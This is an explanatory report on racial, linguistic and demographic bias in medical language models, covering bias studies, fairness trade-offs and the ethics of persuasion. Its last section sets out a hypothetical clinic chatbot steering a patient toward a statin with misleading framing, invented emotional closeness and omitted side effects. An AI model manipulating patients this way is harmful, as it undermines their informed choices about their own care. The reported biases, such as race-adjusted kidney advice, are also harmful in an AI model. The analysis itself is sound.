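Race-based medicine treats race as a biological fact that changes how to read a test or treat a disease. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces how the first widely used equation, published in 1999, came to include race, on the assumption that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. The equation therefore gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function for the same blood test result. The 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so an estimate of 18 became about 21. In the United States, patients start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate is 20 or below, so this adjustment could delay a transplant.

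An expert consensus statement recommended race-free kidney equations in 2021, but older textbooks and websites still contain the old ones, and an LLM trains on both. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude between May and August 2023. They asked each question five times, and two physicians read every answer. All four chatbots repeated debunked claims in at least some answers:

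- **Kidney function.** Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, even when the question did not mention it.
- **Lung capacity.** All four gave race-based answers, but only when the question mentioned race.
- **Skin thickness.** All four described differences between Black and White skin that do not exist.
- **Pain threshold.** GPT-4 correctly said every time that there was no difference, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological one.
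- **Brain size.** All four correctly said that there was no difference.

Some of these errors were accepted medicine until very recently. Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) that the main American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific equations in 2005, and the American society published its statement against them only in April 2023. The claim about skin thickness, by contrast, was simply false. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings during post-training may have corrected the most well-known myths but not more obscure ones, though the companies do not disclose enough for anyone to check.

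Newer models recognise this kind of error much better. AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, an entry in a Stanford database, describes a test in which 13 models had to detect harmful race-based reasoning in 167 medical answers. The database marks the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. However, it is easier for a model to recognise a bad answer than to avoid ever giving one, and the test does not measure how often models offer an outdated equation unprompted.

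### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-documented case of inequity entering through data, a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program, which was not an LLM, used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. Race was not among its inputs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

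Cost is a poor measure of illness when some people get less care for the same illness. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another (the numbers are invented). A predicted cost of $8,000 means four conditions in the first group and five in the second. The program can predict costs perfectly and still rank the second group's patients too low.

The real figures followed this pattern. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The program was still well calibrated for cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Testing it only against cost, its own target, would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong.

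Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores alone.

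Changing the program's target reduced the bias much more than human review did. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the program unchanged. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients originally had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the program still didn't use race as an input.

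Other models have the same problem. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same gap in models trained on US national survey data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that used colon cancer screening as a predictor, although screening mostly shows that someone sees doctors often.

LLM training also relies on stand-ins. Developers want advice that helps patients, but they train the model to predict text and then to please raters. A model can learn spending patterns from its training text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to project higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. These projections may accurately forecast what US hospitals will do, but they become harmful if someone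 uses them to decide how much care a patient needs.

### Raters and guidelines from a few countries

Post-training can only correct errors that the raters recognise. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on the questions from Omiye and colleagues. The model answered questions about race and genetics, lung capacity and brain size well. But some of its answers recommended race-adjusted kidney equations, and most raters reported no bias in those answers. Although this was an evaluation, raters who missed the same bias during training would reward the outdated answer.

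Doctors can also apply guidelines to populations that the evidence behind them doesn't cover. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that the lung equations used worldwide from 2012 had a category for Black people based entirely on data from the United States. Similarly, Mensah (2026) reports in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that the effect of race-free kidney equations on estimates of heart risk remained largely untested in diverse populations outside North America until a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam.

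A model that has learned mostly American guidance may give advice that does not fit the user's country. In the Oxford trial, for example, a British participant got the Australian emergency number. It is plausible that the nationality of raters also changes medical advice, but there is little direct evidence on this.

### The user's language

*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked and corrected every translation. The researchers compared accuracy between six languages with plenty of digital text (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) and three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu).

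The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the second group of languages, where they answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly. None of the open or medically specialised models exceeded 60% in those languages. Models with similar overall accuracy could have very different gaps. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both got about 65% right across all languages, but Qwen's gap was 26.8 points and Gemma's was 9.7.

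Swahili and Zulu accounted for most of the loss. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Accuracy in Thai was only 5.9 points lower, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese. Ten models also wrote free-text answers, which an LLM graded from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both groups of languages. But across all ten models, 59.7% of Zulu answers scored below 3, compared with 10.3% of English ones. 30.9% of Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages.

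The advice a Zulu speaker gets therefore depends heavily on which model the product uses. This matters because hospitals increasingly run open models on their own computers for privacy and cost, as Young and Matthews note. However, the difference between open and proprietary models is partly due to age, since most of the open models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

*HealMed* also shows how easily a study can mismeasure these gaps. Using the uncorrected machine translations shifted average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by 3.8 to 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. These shifts are as large as the language gap for the best models. Because every question started from an English version, the test also could not show whether a model can answer questions about the diseases, drug names and health services of the places where people speak these languages.

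### Spelling, style and dialect

People who write in the same language can also get different answers. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Some prompts used medical terms and a clear structure, while others expressed the same need in less technical, less organised language, as a person with low health literacy might. The researchers also varied how formal the wording was. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the prompts. Another LLM graded each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how much important information it left out.

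Low-literacy wording worsened the score by 0.117 points on average, and all five models showed the effect. Formality made practically no difference to this score. Chinese prompts did slightly better than English ones overall. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, but the answers differed in what they left out.

An effect of 0.117 is small compared with the difference of 0.79 between the best and worst of the five models. The low-literacy prompts also gave less clear context, which may justify a less specific answer, and the study did not measure whether readers understood less or made worse decisions. Still, people who write this way are probably among the least able to fill in what an answer leaves out. Telling the models to simplify the language but keep the medical content reduced omissions in four of them, by about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6,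 but slightly increased omissions in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues, Gourabathina and colleagues found that smaller changes to patients' messages (typing errors, extra spaces and hesitant or dramatic wording) made older models, including GPT-4, more likely to advise managing the problem at home. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites evidence of hidden bias against speakers of African American English. Those experiments did not involve health advice, so the effect of dialect on medical answers is still uncertain.

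### When a patient's group should change the advice

Good health advice often differs from person to person. Some acne drugs cause birth defects, so pregnancy rules them out. A fever needs an urgent blood test after a trip to a region with malaria, but may not otherwise. In both cases the difference in risk is real and large enough to change the decision.

Race is a harder case because a true average can be a poor guide to an individual. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, but it also occurs in others, and a blood test can show whether a person has it. A reasonable rule is to use a patient's group only when it would change the decision, and to replace it with a more direct fact whenever possible. For example, a chatbot can ask whether a user might be pregnant and where they have travelled, rather than guess either from a name.

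A model can turn a real difference between groups into a stereotype by exaggerating it. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions, and compared them with US statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 15 points for GPT-4 in an earlier study. A small sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no actual rates. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) also found that cases written by five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not match real racial distributions.

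These results do not prove that the models would misdiagnose anyone. A model asked to invent one patient may reasonably describe a typical one, but if it does so a thousand times, other patients rarely appear. The exaggeration would do more harm in cases written to teach students, who might then fail to consider the disease in a White patient or suspect it too quickly in a Black one.

Removing race from a calculation does not make it neutral either. Doctors judge a lung test by comparing it with the result they would expect from a healthy person, and average results differ between racial groups in the United States. A lower standard for Black patients hides disease if pollution and poverty cause the difference, but a common standard labels some healthy people as ill if body proportions cause it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using the new race-averaged equations amounts to assuming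 that harmful social and environmental conditions cause 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White adults, whereas they had earlier estimated 26.3%.

Medical societies have made different decisions about using race in clinical equations. Several have dropped it from equations that estimate kidney function, heart risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two kept it in calculators for chest surgery risk and fracture risk, because removing it would have made predictions much less accurate for groups that already get worse care. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports evidence that race-neutral lung function equations improve diagnosis for Black patients and may improve their access to transplants, but it also reports warnings that removing race elsewhere could widen disparities.

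Patients seem less opposed to the use of race than many doctors are. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. In that survey, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, and 87.9% were comfortable if their provider explained the reason. Only 12.8% said that clinical decisions should never use race or ethnicity. This support depends on openness, so it does not extend to a chatbot that infers a user's race from a name or dialect and adjusts its advice without telling them. Anti-discrimination law may also forbid uses of race that most patients would accept.

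### Equal answers, equal accuracy and equal outcomes

People who agree that a chatbot should be fair may still want incompatible kinds of fairness. Suppose 1,000 people with a fever consult a chatbot in each of two regions. A dangerous infection affects 100 of them in region A and 10 in region B. The chatbot gives the same answer to the same message everywhere. In both regions it tells 90% of the dangerously ill to go to hospital, along with 10% of everyone else. Everyone in region B can reach a hospital, but only half the people in region A can.

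| | Region A | Region B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerously ill | 100 | 10 |
| Dangerously ill and sent to hospital | 90 | 9 |
| Sent to hospital unnecessarily | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that advice to go is right | 50% | 8% |
| Dangerously ill but untreated | 55 of 100 | 1 of 10 |

The chatbot treats equal messages equally, and its error rates are the same in both regions. Even so, its advice to go to hospital is much less reliable in region B. If $p$ is the share of people who are dangerously ill, $s$ the share of them that the chatbot sends to hospital, and $f$ the share of everyone else that it sends, then

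$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{sent}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)}$$

Even with the same $s$ and $f$, this probability changes with $p$ unless the chatbot never raises a false alarm. To make the advice equally reliable, the chatbot would have to be stricter in region B. It would then answer the same message differently in the two regions and miss more of region B's ill patients.

Outcomes are also unequal, because people in region A have trouble reaching a hospital. The chatbot could tell them to set out earlier in an illness or help them find transport, but it would again be giving different answers to the same message. In general, the standard definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as perfect predictions or identical disease rates. Researchers call this result the impossibility theorem.

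Lung tests show the same conflict. Race-specific equations produced scores that did not vary with race, but the same score could mean a different risk of death for a Black patient than for a White one. Race-averaged equations largely fix this, which makes them better for treatment decisions. But they give Black people lower scores on average, which can count against Black applicants for jobs such as firefighting. In 1978, US workplace regulators required a race adjustment to prevent this kind of exclusion.

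The right standard therefore depends on what the score or advice is for. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, because the program existed to help people with complex health needs. For a chatbot that tells people whether to seek urgent care, the most important comparison is probably the share of emergencies it misses in each group, because a missed emergency can kill. Even if those shares were equal, more people would go untreated in places like region A, and better advice alone cannot make up for the lack of a hospital that patients can reach.

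## What tests of demographic bias show

Real patients from different groups also differ in age, illness and medical history, so comparing the advice they get cannot show what caused a difference. Written cases avoid this problem because researchers can change one detail about the patient and keep everything else the same. Tests with these cases have found large differences between groups for some medical decisions and none for others.

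### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test usually has four steps:

1. Write a medical case, or adapt one from a real record, and have clinicians check it.
2. Make copies that differ in one detail that should not affect the advice. One copy might describe "a 38-year-old Black woman" and another "a 38-year-old White woman". Many tests also include a control copy with no label.
3. Put each copy to the model in a separate conversation, with the same question and usually a fixed list of answers.
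4. Compare the answers case by case, and average the differences over many cases.

The symptoms in each pair are identical, so a consistent difference must come from the changed detail, and whether it is unfair depends on what that detail is. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one line at a time to children's emergency cases and asked ten open models how urgent each case was. Some lines gave the child's race or insurance status, which should not affect urgency. Another mentioned a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, which could be a sensible reason for caution.

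### The noise floor

A model may also change its answer when the case stays the same, because the software draws tokens with some randomness. The rate of such changes is called the noise floor. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it by running 16 invented cases ten times each through an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent made six yes-or-no decisions per case, and two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. All the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the agent gave the same answer in all ten runs for the other 75.

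The floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of this range, so researchers have to measure the floor for each model.

Suppose a model changes 12% of its answers when the race label changes and 9% when nothing changes. Random variation alone would produce 9 of the 12 points, so only about 3 points of the changes could be due to the label. However, this does not mean that the label has a small effect on decisions. If the model answers "yes" with probability $p_A$ under one label and $p_B$ under the other, then

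$$P(\text{answers differ}) = \text{noise floor} + (p_B - p_A)^2$$

where the noise floor is the average of the floors under the two labels. If a label raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 60%, the floor is 49% and the answers differ 50% of the time. A real effect of ten points has added only one point to the rate of changed answers.

Very different models could therefore produce the 12% and 9% in the example. In one model, the label might completely reverse the answer in 3 cases out of 100 and have no effect on the rest. In another, it might raise the chance of "yes" from 0 to 25% in 48 cases out of 100, an average shift of 12 points over all the cases. For the same reason, a rate of changed answers no higher than the noise floor does not prove that a model is fair.

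A better method is to count the changes in each direction. Suppose 1,000 pairs of cases produce 120 changed answers. If the label had no effect, about half would move towards more urgent care and half towards less. If instead 90 moved towards less urgent care and 30 towards more, the net shift would be 6 percentage points, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This method can still miss a bias that favours a group in some cases and harms it in others.

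### Differences in mental health referrals

The best-known counterfactual test in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models had to judge how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

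The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. The largest differences were in mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for other groups.

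Differences in urgency were much smaller. In an earlier round with 500 cases, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) found significant differences in urgency in only two of the nine models, and these were about 3%. All nine showed significant differences in mental health recommendations.

These results are unlikely to be random noise. Random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over 1,000 cases, but the main patterns were consistent across the nine models. Omar's team also repeated 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions.

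Extra care can be a form of bias. A needless psychiatric referral takes time, may embarrass the patient, and can lead the next doctor to attribute a physical symptom to mental illness. A patient with chest pain may reasonably wonder why being gay prompted a mental health assessment.

Newer models do not necessarily do better. In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, regardless of the other details, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

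Smaller differences of the same kind appear outside emergency medicine. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, put 100 cases from a digestive disease clinic to ten models in June 2025. They compared the odds of a mental health referral for each labelled group with the odds for the same patients without a label:

| Label | Odds ratio for a mental health referral |
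| --- | --- |
| Black and homeless | 1.63 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 |
| Low income | 1.49 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%. That is much smaller than a sixfold difference, but it would affect many people if clinics used the models routinely. ChatGPT o1 wrote the cases, and every model got identically worded questions, so the result might change with other cases or prompts.

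A study of dizziness found effects in the opposite direction. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models every question ten times. The models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points) and for homeless patients (by 7.7 points) than for patients without a label. They also recommended brain scans slightly more often for low-income patients, whereas the models in the *Nature Medicine* study had recommended fewer tests for them.

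In these results, the effect of a label seems to depend on the complaint, though the two studies also used different sets of models. A single prejudice, such as a tendency to see every homeless patient as mentally ill, is hard to reconcile with this pattern. A developer who corrected for too many referrals in one specialty could therefore make things worse in another.

### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews found no detectable disadvantage for minority or female patients when they tested pain decisions in November 2026. They gave 17 models 50 clinician-written cases and six of their own, and ran several of the models with different settings. The patients were men and women from four racial or ethnic groups, and each case either stated the patient's group and sex or implied them with a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid or how strong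 it should be.

Young and Matthews compared each group with White men, which produced 1,386 comparisons. Even if the models were fair, a few dozen of these could look significant by chance, because the usual threshold gives a false positive in one of every 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. After they corrected for this, none of the differences remained significant. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician-written cases, the average pain ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference.

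The opioid results are less certain. The data could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points on the clinician-written cases and about 20 points on the six others. The reference answer in all 50 clinician-written cases was to offer a low dose, so the test could not show whether a model is fair when it should withhold opioids. When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons only within each model, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients.

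The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. On the same clinician-written cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for 6% of White men and Llama 3.2 for 93%. A hospital that checks its model for racial bias but not for how often it recommends high doses overall could miss the larger problem.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they examined different questions and different groups. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while many of the largest effects in the other studies involved gender identity, sexuality, housing or income. Young and Matthews also cite an emergency triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that varied both kinds of detail. There, models made harmful changes to patients' priority when the record mentioned homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but not when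 it mentioned race, language or insurance. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of race or gender in ChatGPT Health.

One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful with race and have paid less attention to homelessness. Another is that models apply the known association between homelessness and mental illness to every homeless patient, whatever the symptoms. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

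The effect of a demographic label also depends on the medical question. In Young and Matthews' study, the facts of the case accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings on the clinician-written cases, leaving little for other factors to explain. Whether someone with stomach pain needs a mental health assessment is much less clear from the facts, so a label can affect the answer more. Tessler and colleagues found that the differences between groups shrank when they gave the models clearer diagnostic information.

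Race can have a large effect on a model's diagnosis when the case is ambiguous. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on clear and ambiguous descriptions of possible anorexia. When the description was clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in every group. When it was ambiguous, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of White patients. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White patients. A patient with anorexia who is diagnosed with depression instead could miss out on treatment for anorexia.

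The exact figures need checking, though. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in any of the 720 responses about White women with ambiguous symptoms. It is unusual for such different models to give so uniform a result, and another team should make sure that nothing else about the vignettes differed. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, were also old by the time they were tested.

Stating a patient's race may produce different results from implying it with a name. Young and Matthews suspected that a stated race might make a model careful and that names would reveal a hidden bias, but they found none. Their results also show that a single name can mislead researchers. Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's, but the difference came almost entirely from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's.

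Newer models seem to have improved on some kinds of demographic bias but not all. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently depending on the patient's race and gender, while newer models apparently do not on the same set of clinician-written cases. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on mental health referrals.

Some apparent conflicts between findings come from statistics. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) reported bias in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were significant. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 11 significant results. The finding is therefore weak evidence of racial bias, but it does not rule out bias.

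A high rate of changed answers can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) found that adding race and sex to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of six models' answers. But some models in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study changed more than 20% of their decisions when nothing in the case had changed. Purkayastha and colleagues also added an age of 45 to questions that did not open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn, so some answers may have changed because the case was confusing.

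### Attempts to reduce bias

The easiest way to reduce bias is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant details. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review of earlier studies, found that prompts and debiasing algorithms showed promise. More recent tests suggest that prompts are unreliable. Aljohani and colleagues told all ten of their models to disregard race, insurance, housing and similar details, but the models still changed their answers.

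Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tried a prompt that asked models to consider the case with all irrelevant facts removed. They wrote two versions of a case of likely epilepsy. In one the patient was a male banker from Texas, and in the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. Each of six models answered each version ten times, with and without the extra prompt. The table shows how often they correctly diagnosed epilepsy:

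| Model | Banker, no extra prompt | Undocumented woman, no extra prompt | Banker, with prompt | Undocumented woman, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

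The prompt reduced the average gap from 45 to 27 percentage points. In a separate case about treatment, it reduced the gap from 25 to 8 points. It removed the diagnostic gap in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 but widened it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4.1's gap shrank mostly because its diagnoses for the banker became much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap without the prompt because it misdiagnosed both patients every time. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as equality.

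This experiment had only two cases. The patients differed in sex, nationality, job and appearance all at once, so it cannot show which detail caused the gap. It does show that a prompt is very easy to add but needs testing on each model, and again whenever the model changes.

Asking a model to reason step by step is another easy way to try to reduce bias. Horiuchi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups with this prompt and ten with a basic prompt. The total number of differences was close to what chance would produce, so this is weak evidence that the step-by-step prompt reduced bias. The prompt did not significantly change accuracy.

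Further training can make a model much more stable. Aljohani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on more than 117,000 cases labelled with the urgency levels nurses assigned. Adding a line about the patient's background changed the model's answer 16.0% of the time before this training and 5.3% of the time afterwards. The researchers switched off random sampling, so noise probably explains little of the improvement. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more stable.

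This method needs a large set of labelled cases and access to the model's weights, so a hospital cannot easily apply it to every commercial chatbot. The nurses' decisions may also be biased, since other studies have found differences in emergency triage by race, sex, language and insurance. A model trained on such decisions could give the same answer whether or not the word "uninsured" appears and still be unfair, because it could copy any tendency the nurses had to underrate certain patients.

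Models can often infer a patient's identity details even when these are removed from the case beforehand. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect race in medical notes after it has been redacted. Patients may also reveal their background in conversation through their name, wording or circumstances.

Removing the mention of homelessness from a prompt can also make the advice worse. Someone who sleeps in a shelter may have nowhere to refrigerate insulin and cannot follow advice to rest at home. Deleting the word prevents a model from using homelessness as evidence of mental illness, which it should not do, but also removes information the model needs to suggest a workable treatment.

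Gathering better clinical information may be the most promising approach, because it can improve the diagnosis and reduce the influence of labels. Tessler and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot should ask about symptoms before it gives advice on an unclear case. This takes more of the patient's time, and researchers have not yet shown that it reduces bias in real conversations.

Sampling several answers and taking the majority would give patients more consistent advice, but if a demographic label shifts most of the answers in the same direction, the majority will shift too. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, a vote over five answers reduced the noise floor by 39% and took roughly five times as much computation.

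### What written cases miss

A counterfactual test changes the patient's demographic label but keeps the symptoms and notes identical, so it cannot detect bias that a doctor has already written into the record. The biased cost-prediction program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed such a test for race, because it did not use race as an input.

The cases are also tidier than real messages. Researchers often open with a phrase such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", which few people would write about themselves. In real messages, people leave out symptoms and reveal their background through spelling, dialect or a passing remark about work. If demographic labels matter most when the facts are unclear, tests with tidy cases may underestimate bias in ordinary conversations. But a label that stands out in a short case might have less influence in a long medical record.

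Small choices in a test's design can hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score, and the models repeated it in 60% to 100% of responses. The test would have found equal treatment because the models were copying the score instead of assessing pain. Young and Matthews removed the scores from the main study, but patients may well give one to a chatbot.

Most of these tests had the model pick one option from a short list, often while playing a doctor. They provide little evidence about whether a chatbot explains things less fully to some patients, asks them fewer questions or speaks to them with less respect. They also don't measure how doctors act on the model's answer. A doctor might ignore a needless referral, or accept it more readily for a homeless patient than for a banker.

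Counterfactual tests can show that a demographic detail changes a model's advice, but not how that change affects health. To learn whether real patients are worse off, researchers would have to follow people after a model has advised them and compare missed diagnoses, delays and unnecessary treatment between groups. That would require information about patients' backgrounds, which many people reasonably hesitate to give a chatbot company. Because groups differ in more than one way, the comparison could reveal unequal outcomes without showing how much the model contributed to them.

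## When persuading a patient becomes manipulation

An answer can be accurate, suitably cautious and the same for every patient, and still steer patients in ways they would object to. Doctors persuade patients all the time, often rightly, so it is hard to say when persuasion becomes manipulation. Philosophers disagree about this, and a chatbot reply that is manipulative by one account can be acceptable by another.

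### One patient and four replies

Take a 58-year-old who feels well but has raised cholesterol. A doctor has prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Out of 100 people like this one, 8 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without the drug and 6 would with it (the figures are invented). Some people get muscle pain on a statin, and the drug slightly raises the risk of diabetes. The patient hesitates and asks a clinic's chatbot, which the clinic has instructed to get more patients to accept statins. The chatbot could reply in four ways:

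- **Facts.** It gives both numbers and the side effects, and explains why a doctor might recommend the drug.
- **Framing.** It tells the patient that a statin "cuts your risk by a quarter". This is true, because $(8-6)/8 = 25\%$, but the same benefit is also 2 percentage points, and 98 of the 100 people would fare the same either way.
- **Invented closeness.** It writes, "I've come to care about you, and I'd be heartbroken if you had a stroke that one pill could have prevented."
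- **Omission.** It gives the accurate numbers and leaves out the side effects.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In the paper's terms, persuading someone means openly offering them reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to them, while coercing them means removing every acceptable option but one. In both cases the person knows what is going on. A manipulator steers the decision without the person knowing, usually by exploiting some weakness in how they decide, so that the decision is no longer fully their own.

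Their example is a martini lover who ought not to drink. Friends who openly put martinis in front of this person are tempting but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and resist. Other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them. These friends are manipulating the person, even though the person ends up making a better decision by their own standards.

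On this account, leaving out the side effects is manipulation, and so is the framing if the patient can't easily tell that the clinic picked the more impressive number. More surprisingly, even a complete and accurate answer counts as manipulation, as the articles did, if the chatbot conceals that the clinic wants more patients on statins. This seems harsh, though a patient who later learned of the clinic's aim might well see the conversation differently.

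The idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits the software's invented closeness least well. A patient may know that software has no feelings to hurt and still feel guilty. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues from cases like this that manipulation can be overt. In one of them, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels even though the guilt trip is obvious.

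Klenk also objects to what follows if manipulation must be hidden. A patient who sees through a trick was then never manipulated, and whether a chatbot manipulates depends on how alert its user is. That puts part of the blame on victims and makes educating patients look like a complete remedy, when the fault lies with whoever designed the trick. The objection is especially strong in health care, because people who are ill or frightened find it hard to stay alert to tricks.

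### Faulty beliefs, faulty feelings and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. As Susser and colleagues summarise it, beliefs, desires and emotions are like levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means pushing a lever away from its ideal setting. Noggle uses the settings the manipulator considers ideal, whereas Barnhill uses those that serve the other person's interests.

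Under this test, the omission is manipulative because it leaves the patient believing that the drug has no side effects, and the invented closeness is manipulative because it makes the patient feel guilty towards a computer program. The framing is manipulative if the patient hears "a quarter" and wrongly concludes that the statin saves 25 people in 100, but not if the patient asks "a quarter of what?" The factual reply passes the test. Susser and colleagues object that the friends with the martinis create a desire the person has no good reason to act on, but do so openly enough that the choice remains the person's own.

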